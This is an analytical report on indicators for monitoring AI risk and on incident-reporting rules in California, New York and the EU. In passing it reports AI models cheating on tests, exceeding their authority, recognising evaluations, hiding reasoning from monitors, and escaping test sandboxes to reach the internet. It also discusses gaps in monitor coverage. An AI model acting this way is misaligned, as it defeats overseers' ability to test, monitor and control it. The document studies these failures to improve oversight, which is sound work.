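What an indicator measures largely determines who has the data and what errors the figure may contain. The publication intervals in the table seem feasible but do not reflect current practice.

| What it measures | Example | Who holds the data | How often | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Length of task an agent can finish | Developers and outside testers | With each new model | The model has seen the answers, or cheats |
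| Tendency to misbehave | Share of test runs in which a model exceeds its authority | Developers, and testers with access | With each new model | The model recognises the test |
| Safeguards | Share of staged attacks that a monitor catches | Developers | Monthly | Real attacks differ from staged ones |
| Exposure | Number of agents that can reach hospital networks | Developers, cloud companies, hospitals | Quarterly | Each holder counts differently |
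| Near misses | Intrusions stopped before they did harm | Developers and the organisations attacked | Monthly | The count rises when people search harder |
| Realised losses | Deaths, injuries and money lost | Hospitals, insurers, incident databases | Yearly | Figures arrive late, and AI's part is often unclear |

For network intrusion, hacking tests belong in the first row and attack counts in the last two.

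Capability figures are available earliest, but success in a test doesn't always demonstrate the capability being tested. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-made summary of a METR report, states that 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating. At that rate, only about 84 of every 100 successes show the skill that the testers wanted to measure. Testers should count the other 16 as evidence of a tendency to misbehave.

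Tests can easily miss rare misbehaviour. If a model behaves well in all of *n* independent runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). A model that behaves well in 1,000 runs could therefore still misbehave in about 3 of every 1,000 tasks. If agents based on that model carried out ten million tasks a week, they could misbehave in up to about 30,000 of them. This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as it does in tests.

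Counts of incidents and near misses depend on how thoroughly people search for them. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins in July 2026, a rate of one per 47,000 test transcripts scanned. The scan had missed another set of transcripts from tests with internet access, and in August the company found a fourth break-in there, dating from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company first scanned for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged. This search found the same four break-ins and no others as serious, a rate of about one per 120 million transcripts.

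The apparent rate fell by a factor of about 2,500 only because the wider search included many transcripts from other kinds of work. Anyone who publishes such a count should also publish how many records they searched, what kind they were, and how the search worked.

Exposure is hard to measure because people first have to agree on what to count. A thousand copies of one agent could count as one agent or as a thousand, and permission to read a hospital's files may or may not count as access. Disaster agencies still have no standard measure that an AI scheme could adopt, though UNDRR and ISC recommend that a dedicated group of experts define and standardise both exposure and vulnerability. In the meantime, an AI scheme could use narrower, verifiable counts, such as the number of hospitals that run a particular software product.

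### A checklist and two examples

A usable indicator needs an exact definition, a unit, a data holder who will release the figures, a baseline, a link to the hazard, and some resistance to gaming (improving the number without reducing the danger).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an updated threshold for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. One indicator that could inform such a threshold is uplift, the difference a model makes to people's scores on a planning exercise. Testers let one group use the model and give another only ordinary internet access, then specialists mark both groups' plans.

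One candidate indicator for loss of control is the share of harmful actions that a company's monitors catch. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner, the monitors in that assessment had a catch rate of over 80% in artificial scenarios.

| | Uplift on a biological planning exercise | Monitor catch rate |
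|---|---|---|
| Definition | Average score with the model minus average score without it | Share of staged harmful actions that the monitor flags |
| Unit | Points on a marking scheme | Per cent |
| Data holder | The developer and its outside evaluators | The developer, and METR during an assessment |
| Baseline | The group without the model | Over 80% in early 2026 |
| Link to the hazard | Partial, because a plan is only one step towards an attack | Close, but only for the activity that monitors cover |
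| Resistance to gaming | Moderate, since a developer could choose an exercise that its model does badly on | Low, since a developer could stage obvious attacks |

The baseline in the uplift trial can shift. If ordinary internet search starts to include good AI-written answers, the group without the model will do better and the measured uplift will shrink, even though the model is as dangerous as before. Testers should therefore publish both groups' scores as well as the difference. They should keep the exercise itself secret, because it could help an attacker.

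The word "novel" in Anthropic's threshold also makes uplift harder to measure. A trial with beginners mostly measures whether a model can help people follow known methods. Testing whether it can help them develop something new requires specialists, who are scarce, so trials may have to be small. If each group has 20 people and scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error on the difference between the groups' averages is about 9 points either way, and the trial could easily miss an uplift of 5 points.

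The monitor's catch rate should be reported alongside its coverage, the share of agent activity it watches. If monitors watch 75% of what a company's agents do and catch 80% of the harmful actions there, they catch only 60% overall. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the August report, lists a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. It also lists grading pressure on the models' written reasoning during training. Such pressure can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, and a monitor that reads the reasoning would then catch less in practice than it did in earlier tests.

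### Why benchmark scores expire

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and it stops being useful as an indicator once models can do nearly all of them. This happened in 2026 to METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI agent completes half of the time. According to URIBurner, the best agents' horizon had passed two days by the February–March assessment, and the test suite was saturated, meaning it had too few hard tasks left to show the agents' limit.

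The agents kept improving. In a June progress report, METR (2026) described tasks that require an agent to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code, and found that current agents could complete some that would take people weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Anyone still plotting scores from the saturated suite would see the curve flatten and might conclude that progress had stopped.

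Leaked answers cause the opposite error, so a single benchmark can exaggerate progress in one year and hide it in the next. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that 64 tasks in HCAST, the collection behind much of the time-horizon test, have public solutions. That is about 34% of the collection, and it isn't clear how many of the 64 are among the 97 tasks that METR used. A model trained on those solutions could score higher without being more capable.

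To keep a series going, testers need to run the old and new tests on the same models before the old test saturates. Suppose three models have time horizons of 4, 8 and 16 hours on the old test and 5, 10 and 20 hours on the new one. The new figures are all 1.25 times the old ones, so an analyst can divide later results by 1.25 and continue the old curve. Statisticians do much the same when they change the basket of goods in a price index. If the ratios were instead 1.1, 1.5 and 3, the tests would be measuring different things, and it would be more honest to start a new series and mark the break on the chart.

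Testers need to run both the old test and its replacement on older models. Companies sometimes withdraw those models, so testers should prepare the replacement early. They might start when the best model scores above 70% on the old test. They should keep at least some of the new tasks secret and report the test's version number with the results, much as a UN hazard record needs to show whether its code is from before or after 2025.

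### What current indicators can detect

In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. They agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

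The review was fairly light and was based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

The conclusion of low risk therefore depended mostly on capability indicators, which is worrying for anyone who wants to monitor loss of control. Capability is rising quickly, so the conclusion could soon be out of date. Monitoring would then have to rely on indicators of misbehaviour and safeguards, which METR trusted less.

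The doubt about misbehaviour tests concerns their sensitivity, which is the chance that a test detects a problem that exists. Suppose there is a 10% chance beforehand that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that the test never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance is

(0.10 × (1 − s)) ÷ (0.10 × (1 − s) + 0.90),

where *s* is the sensitivity. If *s* is 95%, the chance falls to about 0.6%. If *s* is only 20%, it falls to about 8%, so the clean result has hardly changed anything. For current alignment tests, nobody has a well-founded value for *s*.

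One reason is evaluation awareness, where a model recognises a test and may behave better because of it. In March, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement was over the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, partly because evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. Anthropic's August report acknowledges as limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes and that its models may have stronger hidden capabilities.

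Training can also make a benchmark score an unreliable indicator. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra considers it hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game the benchmarks.

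An imperfect indicator can still show a trend if its error stays the same. In these tests the error may change, because models may get better at recognising tests. If a model exceeds its authority in 10% of test runs and its successor does so in 4%, the newer model may be better behaved or only better at recognising tests. Testers should therefore publish an estimate of how often the model recognised the test next to the misbehaviour rate. A fall in misbehaviour is stronger evidence of better behaviour if recognition has not risen.

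### Key risk indicators and public monitoring

Banks and other large companies often choose a small number of "key risk indicators". For a bank, these might include failed payments and staff turnover. Each indicator has someone responsible for it and a limit that requires a response when crossed. Risk managers often pair risk indicators with control indicators, which measure whether the safeguards work. For instance, an AI company could pair the time horizon with the monitor catch rate. It could then require a catch rate of at least 95%, confirmed by outsiders, before it lets agents with a horizon of more than a week work on its own systems.

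Public monitoring of AI covers parts of such a scheme. METR tests the capabilities of public models, and its pilot assessment also looked at safeguards and incidents inside four companies. URIBurner counts 44 misalignment incidents in that assessment. METR's June report plots incidents by deceptiveness and by overreach, which is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended. The OECD's monitor and MIT's tracker, described earlier, cover incidents that have reached the press or a public database. None of these projects regularly measures exposure, so they can show that agents are becoming more capable but not how many hospitals those agents could reach.

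Much of the most useful data is inside AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has instead started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

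Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable but wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other companies can copy methods that work, outside scientists can form their own views, and people can more easily notice when an evaluator is too friendly. A monitoring scheme can provide some of these benefits even when the raw data stay secret, because a company can usually publish an indicator's definition, its value, the margin of error and any change in method without revealing how it trains its models.

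### Observed and forecast triggers

AI systems could speed up the development of more powerful AI until people can no longer develop safeguards fast enough. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this acceleration, which applies if the speed-up is either observed or expected. Because either is enough, a record should distinguish what people have measured from what they expect.

One of Anthropic's early indicators was weak. For its February 2026 risk report, the company used a survey of how its staff worked with its models. In a review published in May, METR (2026) concluded that the results provided little evidence about overall risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way they were framed. Anthropic had also counted missing answers as "no". METR still agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but it based this on other evidence, including its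 own tests. It asked for more leading indicators and pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a factor above 2 plausible, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. "Not yet 2" was accurate for that indicator, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

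In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The same day, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR disclosed this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), along with the fact that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

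Public data alone could give a different answer than data that includes internal models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump, with no lasting change in speed. One estimate of the acceleration rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when the latest internal models were included.

On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Cotra, by contrast, concluded from METR's findings and the company's policy that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had already been crossed.

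A forecast trigger is useful because safeguards take time to build. If a company needs six months to build better monitoring, it has to start six months before the danger arrives, when there may be nothing to measure yet. But a forecast is easier to adjust than a measurement. A company that wanted to avoid a costly duty could predict slower progress, and nobody could show that the prediction was wrong until later.

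Observed triggers can also be ambiguous. If a rule set the limit at a speed-up of 2, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would leave unclear whether the company had crossed that limit. The rule would have to state how much certainty it requires. For example, it could apply once there is at least a 50% chance that the true speed-up exceeds 2.

A monitoring scheme should therefore record observed and forecast triggers separately. An entry for an observed trigger should give the measured value, its range, the date and who measured it. An entry for a forecast trigger should give the predicted value, the expected date and a probability, so that others can check the forecast. In this case there would be one entry for Anthropic's forecast of November 10 and another for METR's judgement that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold. A single entry reading "threshold met, November 2026" would suggest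 that someone had measured the crossing that month, and would hide the possibility that it had happened at least four months earlier.

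## Testing the scheme on real incidents and between raters

Companies use capability thresholds to decide when to strengthen their safeguards. Governments also need rules for events that have already happened, specifying what developers must report, when the reporting period starts, and when it ends. Someone then has to apply those rules to an unclear case, often within days, and a colleague with the same facts may reach a different answer.

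### Reporting deadlines in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law's text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
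- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same four kinds of incident but allows only 72 hours to report them. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

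The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by the harm that results, not by what the model did. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. For the most advanced general-purpose models, the voluntary Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of model weights), ten for a death and 15 for the other harms.

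| | California | New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When it determines that an incident happened, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | When it learns that its model was involved |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office |

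When a reporting deadline starts running can matter as much as its length. Suppose engineers have good reason to believe on March 4 that a model deceived them and switched off its monitoring, and an investigation confirms this on March 15. In New York, a report would be due by March 7. In California, it would be due by March 19 if "discovering" an incident means having good reason to believe it happened, or by March 30 if it means confirming it. All the deadlines run from when the developer notices something, so a company that finds a January break-in in August may still report it on time.

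The state laws also leave out much of what developers disclosed in 2026. The broadcaster KQED reported that in July OpenAI paused a pre-release model that had escaped an isolated test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Unless someone was hurt or a larger harm followed, California could require a report only if the model had deceived OpenAI in a way that met the law's criteria. In an earlier case, a researcher challenged a version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then built its own route to the wider internet. The law exempts tests designed to bring out deception, but lawyers could dispute whether that exemption covers the route to the internet, which nobody had asked for.

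California keeps these reports confidential and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027. New York will do the same a year later. Both states let members of the public report incidents too. Gluck points out that only California protects employees who speak up. This protection matters because employees may be the only people outside management who know about an incident.

### Eight questions in sequence

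Gomez and colleagues worked out when a country should involve others in an AI incident. They started from 27 candidate criteria, kept eight, and arranged them as questions for an assessor to answer in order:

1. Was AI a causal factor, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Is the AI system in scope?
3. Has an immediate condition been met? There are three: a model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; someone stole the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed containment; or the developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct the system or shut it down.
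4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor treats them as one and adds up the harm.
5. Does the harm belong to a recognised category, and has it reached "severe" or "catastrophic" on MIT's five-level scale?
6. Do countries need to work together to stop the incident spreading or to respond to its spread?
7. Will irreversible harm in one country have consequences in others?
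8. Was this a near miss that could have been severe, with a fault that other systems may share?

If the assessor answers "yes" on the immediate conditions, severity, spread or irreversible harm, the incident is escalated to an international response. If the assessor answers "yes" only on the near-miss question, the incident leads to an alert, which passes on information or offers help. The assessor discards all other incidents.

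For irreversible harm, the assessor scores four layers from 0 (fully recoverable) to 1 (permanent): stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state, and repairing the damage to society. The assessor starts with the worst score consistent with the evidence for each layer, then revises it as more becomes known. Scores can differ between layers. For example, a system may have stopped doing harm even though its developer has permanently lost control of it.

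Gomez and colleagues left intent out of the eight questions because investigators rarely know it in the first hours and because international health rules apply to an outbreak whether or not somebody caused it. This is another reason to record cause in a separate field.

### What happened to the ten incidents

The team then applied the questions to ten documented incidents and to variants with changed details, such as the number of countries affected. Of the ten incidents, the team escalated five, classed two as alerts, and discarded three.

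| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored spies use Claude against organisations in several countries | Escalate | A serious attack that investigators could trace |
| Users of xAI's Grok make sexualised images of real people, at about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate | Small harms that form a pattern across borders |
| Researchers find an open database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, with 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | Near miss |
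| Chatbot users suffer delusions, dependence and suicidal thoughts | Escalate | Spread across borders |
| An AI agent publicly attacks a programmer who rejected its code | Alert | The fault may affect other systems |
| Indian police stop an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | Nobody has confirmed that AI played a part |
| Israel's army reportedly uses AI to choose targets | Discard | Military use |
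| OpenAI does not warn police about a user who later carries out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI might have revealed the danger but did not cause it |
| Russian military intelligence funds a campaign of AI-made fake news | Escalate | Pattern, spread and lasting damage |
| The Russia-aligned Pravda network plants disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Pattern, spread and lasting damage |

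The questions worked best for sudden, serious events in which AI's role was clear. They also led to an alert about Moltbook, where researchers gained access in less than three minutes and the platform fixed the vulnerability within hours. A scheme that counted only actual harm would have ranked this case low, even though a criminal could have used the tokens to control other people's agents.

Several outcomes don't follow from the published rules. The scope question excludes no domains, not even military ones, yet the team discarded the Israeli case as out of scope. They estimated that it would otherwise have been the most severe of the ten. The rules also keep a case open while AI's role is unclear. That seems to describe the ricin plot, but the team discarded it too. An assessor who followed the rules as written would escalate six incidents, classify two as alerts, keep one open and discard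 one.

The reason for escalating the Grok case is also unclear. In one passage, Gomez and colleagues say it escalated on the severity question, because thousands of images together caused severe harm. In another, they say it did not reach "severe" in any category and escalated only because it crossed borders. The case had middling scores in several categories, but the scale has no way to add them up. The scale also gives no extra weight to harm to children, although nearly 10% of the images that one research group recovered showed minors in sexual activities.

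The test is more useful for finding where such rules fail than for measuring how well they work. Ten incidents are too few to estimate how often the questions would fail. The team chose the cases to cover different risks and test difficult boundaries, so a result of five in ten doesn't mean that half of all AI incidents need an international response. The two Russian cases also overlap, since both include the same entry in the AI Incident Database. Most importantly, the team tested their own framework, and nobody else decided beforehand what the right outcomes were. They acknowledge that the sample is small and that other assessors might judge the cases differently, and they recommend exercises with a wider group.

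### Waiting for confirmed harm

The test and a review of existing laws revealed four causes of missed incidents. One is that most legal triggers require harm to have happened. If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer can see that someone took the files but probably not what the thief does with them on servers in another country. SB 53 requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury, and by then it may be too late to stop the thief. (For whistleblowers the law uses a slightly wider definition that includes damage to property. Gomez and colleagues quote that version, but it doesn't apply to the reporting duty.)

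Their remedy comes from the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country to report certain health events to the World Health Organization (WHO). A country must report even a single case of smallpox, polio from the wild virus, SARS or a new type of human influenza, even if it may not spread. Gomez and colleagues would put an AI event on such a list if there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the harm. Their three immediate conditions are meant to meet this standard.

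The AI conditions are harder to apply than the WHO's. A laboratory can confirm smallpox, but people may disagree about whether a chatbot's advice was "expert-level" or whether a stolen model gives criminals a "significant uplift". The list would work better if it named facts a developer can check, such as "a full copy of the weights left the company's servers, and the company had already classified the model as high-risk for biology". The EU Code comes close to this by requiring developers to report stolen weights within five days, even if nobody has been hurt.

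A list of events that must always be reported would also give developers less discretion over what to report. Developers see most dangers first but have the least incentive to report them, which is a good argument for compulsory reports. But early reports will include false alarms, and if there are too many, officials may stop taking them seriously.

### Judging each incident alone

A million fake images or upsetting conversations might together reach a threshold for severe harm that a single one never would, but SB 53's single-incident clause gives no way to add up the harm.

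Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a bank must treat repeated computer failures as one major incident if they happened at least twice within six months, had the same apparent root cause, and together meet the criteria for a major incident. Gomez and colleagues summarise the rule as requiring either a shared cause or the six-month window, but it requires both. If either were enough, a bank would have to add a power cut in January to an unrelated software fault in May.

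For AI, they distinguish three kinds of shared cause and suggest a different time window for each:

- **Technical:** the incidents involve the same model, dataset or software component. The window is about 30 days.
- **Contextual:** different systems are used in the same way or by similar people, as with companion chatbots. The window is about 60 days.
- **Capability:** different models develop the same behaviour, such as flattering users. The window is about 90 days, because reports from several companies take longer to accumulate.

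The rule doesn't specify whether assessors should link each attack to the one before or look back only 30 days from the latest attack. In the earlier example of the gang that attacks 40 hospitals over six weeks, the first method counts all 40 attacks as one incident with 80 deaths, while the second leaves out about the first two weeks. An attacker who left 31 days between attacks would avoid the technical window under either method, so it would be safer to keep an incident open for as long as investigators believe the same campaign or flaw is active.

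Aggregation also requires data that no single company has. A developer can recognise a fault in its own model, but only a central body could notice that chatbots from five companies had begun to encourage delusions. Even that body might miss campaigns like the Russian influence operation, which left no signal in any developer's systems. People uncovered it through intelligence work, journalism and tests of chatbots' answers.

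### Thresholds that nobody can test

The EU's definition includes an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". An engineer handling an incident overnight can't determine whether this has happened, though a court could after months of argument. The engineer would have to know every relevant obligation, decide what breaches each one, and find signs of a breach in the company's data. "Serious harm to a person's health" is simpler, but the engineer still has to guess what counts as serious, usually without any medical information.

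Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes in advance. For health, this could be a hospital stay or a doctor's report that links an injury to the system. For discrimination in hiring, regulators could borrow a US rule of thumb that compares selection rates. If a program selects 30% of male applicants and 21% of female applicants, the women's rate is 70% of the men's. That is below the usual 80% cut-off, so the company would have to report the disparity and investigate it. The disparity might have a lawful explanation, so the substitute should trigger a report and not a finding of guilt.

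People can find untestable wording by trying to use it, for example in a tabletop exercise where officials and engineers work through an invented incident under time pressure and note each question they can't answer. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, also favour starting with provisional definitions, even imperfect ones, and improving them with experience.

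### Treating standing conditions as events

Harm from conversations with chatbots has no clear beginning or end. A popular chatbot is available in most countries, so the answer to the question about cross-border spread will be the same every week. If that answer is enough to escalate, officials will be escalating constantly, but if they ignore it, they may not notice when the harm gets worse.

Banks have the same difficulty with card fraud, which happens every day. They track losses against a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. Gomez and colleagues propose the same approach for AI in three steps: agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously, and set limits on abnormal change.

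Agreement on categories is still some way off. OpenAI has estimated how many users show signs of a mental health crisis. Anthropic has studied an overlapping but different problem, "disempowerment", which includes having a distorted view of reality. In 1.5 million conversations, it found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than 1 in 1,000 and mild forms in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. The paper gives a figure of about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week with risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, but elsewhere gives more than 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania alone. The second group should be part of the first and so can't be larger, which means at least one of the labels must be wrong.

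Here is how a tolerance could work, with a baseline of 0.07%, the rate that the paper takes from OpenAI. Suppose a company checks a random sample of a million users each week. It would expect to flag

1,000,000 × 0.0007 = 700 users.

By chance alone, the count would vary from week to week with a standard deviation of about √700, or 26. If the company sets its tolerance three standard deviations above the baseline, the limit is

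700 + 3 × √700 ≈ 780 users, or 0.078%.

Chance alone would push the count over this limit about once in 14 years. If the company flagged 900 users in one week, it would have to report the rise. For a service with 800 million weekly users, an increase from 0.07% to 0.09% would mean 160,000 more people with such signs. Holidays or news events would add to the variation, so the company should base the limit on several months of past data.

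The sample must be large. With only 10,000 users, the company would expect to flag seven and the limit would be about 15, so it couldn't distinguish a rise to nine from chance variation.

A slow increase can go undetected if the baseline moves. Suppose the rate grows by 1% a week. Against the fixed baseline, the count would pass 780 after about 11 weeks. But if the company compared each week with the average of the previous eight, the count would always be less than 5% above that average and would normally stay within the tolerance, even though the rate would rise by 68% in a year. The baseline should therefore stay fixed until an outside body agrees to change it.

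A tolerance also doesn't establish whether the baseline is acceptable, which each developer currently decides for itself. British financial regulators ask firms to define the point at which a disruption becomes intolerable, and AI regulators could set an absolute ceiling in addition to the limit on change. They should watch the number of people as well as the rate. If the service gained 50% more users and the rate stayed at 0.07%, another 280,000 people a week would show these signs without triggering an alarm.

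### How to measure agreement between raters

The ten-incident test doesn't show whether another team would have reached the same answers. Two people can check this by classifying the same incidents independently. The simplest measure is the share of incidents on which they agree, but this can be misleading when nearly all incidents are minor. Two raters who hardly read the reports could then agree most of the time by marking incidents as minor by default.

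Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater used each category. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two officials decide which of 100 incidents to escalate:

| | Official B escalates | Official B does not |
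|---|---|---|
| Official A escalates | 4 | 4 |
| Official A does not | 4 | 88 |

They agree on 92 of the 100. Each escalates 8% of the incidents, so the agreement expected by chance is

pₑ = 0.08² + 0.92² ≈ 0.853,

and kappa is

κ = (0.92 − 0.853) ÷ (1 − 0.853) ≈ 0.46.

Researchers often call a value like this "moderate". The table shows why it is so much lower than 92%. Of the 12 incidents that at least one official wanted to escalate, they agreed on only four. If they had agreed to escalate 46 incidents, agreed not to escalate another 46, and disagreed on the remaining eight, with each official wanting to escalate four of those, they would still have agreed on 92%, but kappa would be 0.84. Kappa depends on how common each category is, so anyone who publishes it should publish the table too.

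For severity levels, weighted kappa treats a disagreement between levels 1 and 5 as worse than one between levels 3 and 4. This is useful for describing how consistently raters use the whole scale. But if level 4 triggers a report, disagreements between levels 3 and 4 matter most, so the raters should also calculate ordinary kappa for the yes-or-no decision to report.

### Published figures for AI incidents

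The best-known automatic rater is the language model behind the MIT tracker. MIT says the model agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, but it gives no number and says an article is forthcoming. Readers can't judge the claim without the number, because this level of agreement would be low if the experts often disagreed.

Mylius (2025), who built the tool, reported earlier in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that its severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two levels for about 20% of spot-checked incidents. Disagreement was more common for harms rated from the wording of the reports than for those with numbers, such as deaths or financial losses. A few ratings were much further apart, sometimes because the reports were inconsistent or contained little information. Mylius called the results preliminary, and later versions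 of the tool may do better.

An error of one level matters most near a threshold. Suppose the threshold is level 4, and that 200 of 1,000 incidents belong at level 3, 40 at level 4 and none at level 5. If the tool rates 10% of each group one level too high and 10% one level too low, 20 incidents from level 3 would cross the threshold and four from level 4 would fall below it. The tool would then place 56 incidents at level 4 or higher, and more than a third of them wouldn't belong there. A person should therefore check every incident that the tool places at level 3 or higher.

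Rao's team found that GPT-4o agreed with MIT's risk-category labels 83% of the time. If all seven domains were equally common, chance agreement would be one in seven and kappa would be about 0.80. The domains are not equally common, so the true value is probably somewhat lower. This is respectable agreement, but the labels describe risks from research papers, which are usually tidier than news reports of an incident.

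High agreement doesn't prove that the raters are right. Two copies of one language model may agree almost perfectly because they make the same mistakes. A test should include people from different organisations, since a developer's employee and a regulator may read the same facts differently, and it should measure agreement on each field separately. If raters agree on the type of event but not on how much a person directed it, the definition for the second field needs rewriting.

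### How consistently health officials decide

The WHO's rules have been tested in this way. For an event that isn't on the always-report list, national officials ask whether its impact is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If they answer yes to any two of these four questions, the country must notify the WHO.

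In 2009, Thomas Haustein and colleagues asked the responsible officials in 193 countries to apply these rules to ten invented events, and 74% replied. A panel of experts judged the same events separately. A median of 82% of officials agreed with the panel on the five events it would have reported, but a median of only 51% agreed on the other five. About half of the officials would therefore have reported an event that the experts thought unnecessary to report.

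For a warning system, it is better to err in this direction, because an unnecessary notification usually does less harm than a missed epidemic. But these officials had only four short questions to answer and a complete written description of each event. AI assessors would probably agree less, because they would have eight questions, several of them with many parts, and would often begin with incomplete information from a company. Haustein's team recommended clearer definitions and more specific criteria, and the designers of an AI scheme should test both on invented cases before anyone's legal duties depend on them.

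### When reports rise but incidents don't

Even consistent raters can classify only the incidents that people report. If 1,000 incidents happen every year and the share that people report rises from 10% to 20%, the number of reports doubles without any change in safety. That share may rise in New York in 2027, when the new law takes effect, so an increase in reports to the state that year would be weak evidence of growing danger.

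Another problem with voluntary databases is that their contributors are not typical of the people who know about incidents. According to Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, while developers hold much of the information. The main databases also rely largely on English-language media, so a failure in Texas is more likely to be recorded than the same failure in Vietnam.

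Aviation shows that better coverage is possible. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that US authorities receive reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. At that level, better reporting alone could raise the count by at most 10%. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. The Federal Aviation Administration also runs eight voluntary programmes for different groups, such as pilots, flight attendants and technicians.

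Wei and Heim warn against using a single system both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because people who fear a fine will not volunteer information. A separate, confidential channel for near misses could therefore exist alongside the reports that California and New York require. Analysts should count the compulsory and confidential reports separately, since a change in penalties could affect one count and not the other.

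Analysts can estimate the missing incidents by comparing two sources, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and seeing how many marked ones they catch later. If one source lists *a* incidents, another lists *b*, and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is *a* × *b* ÷ *m*. In this invented example, a hospital regulator and a public database both record AI failures in hospitals:

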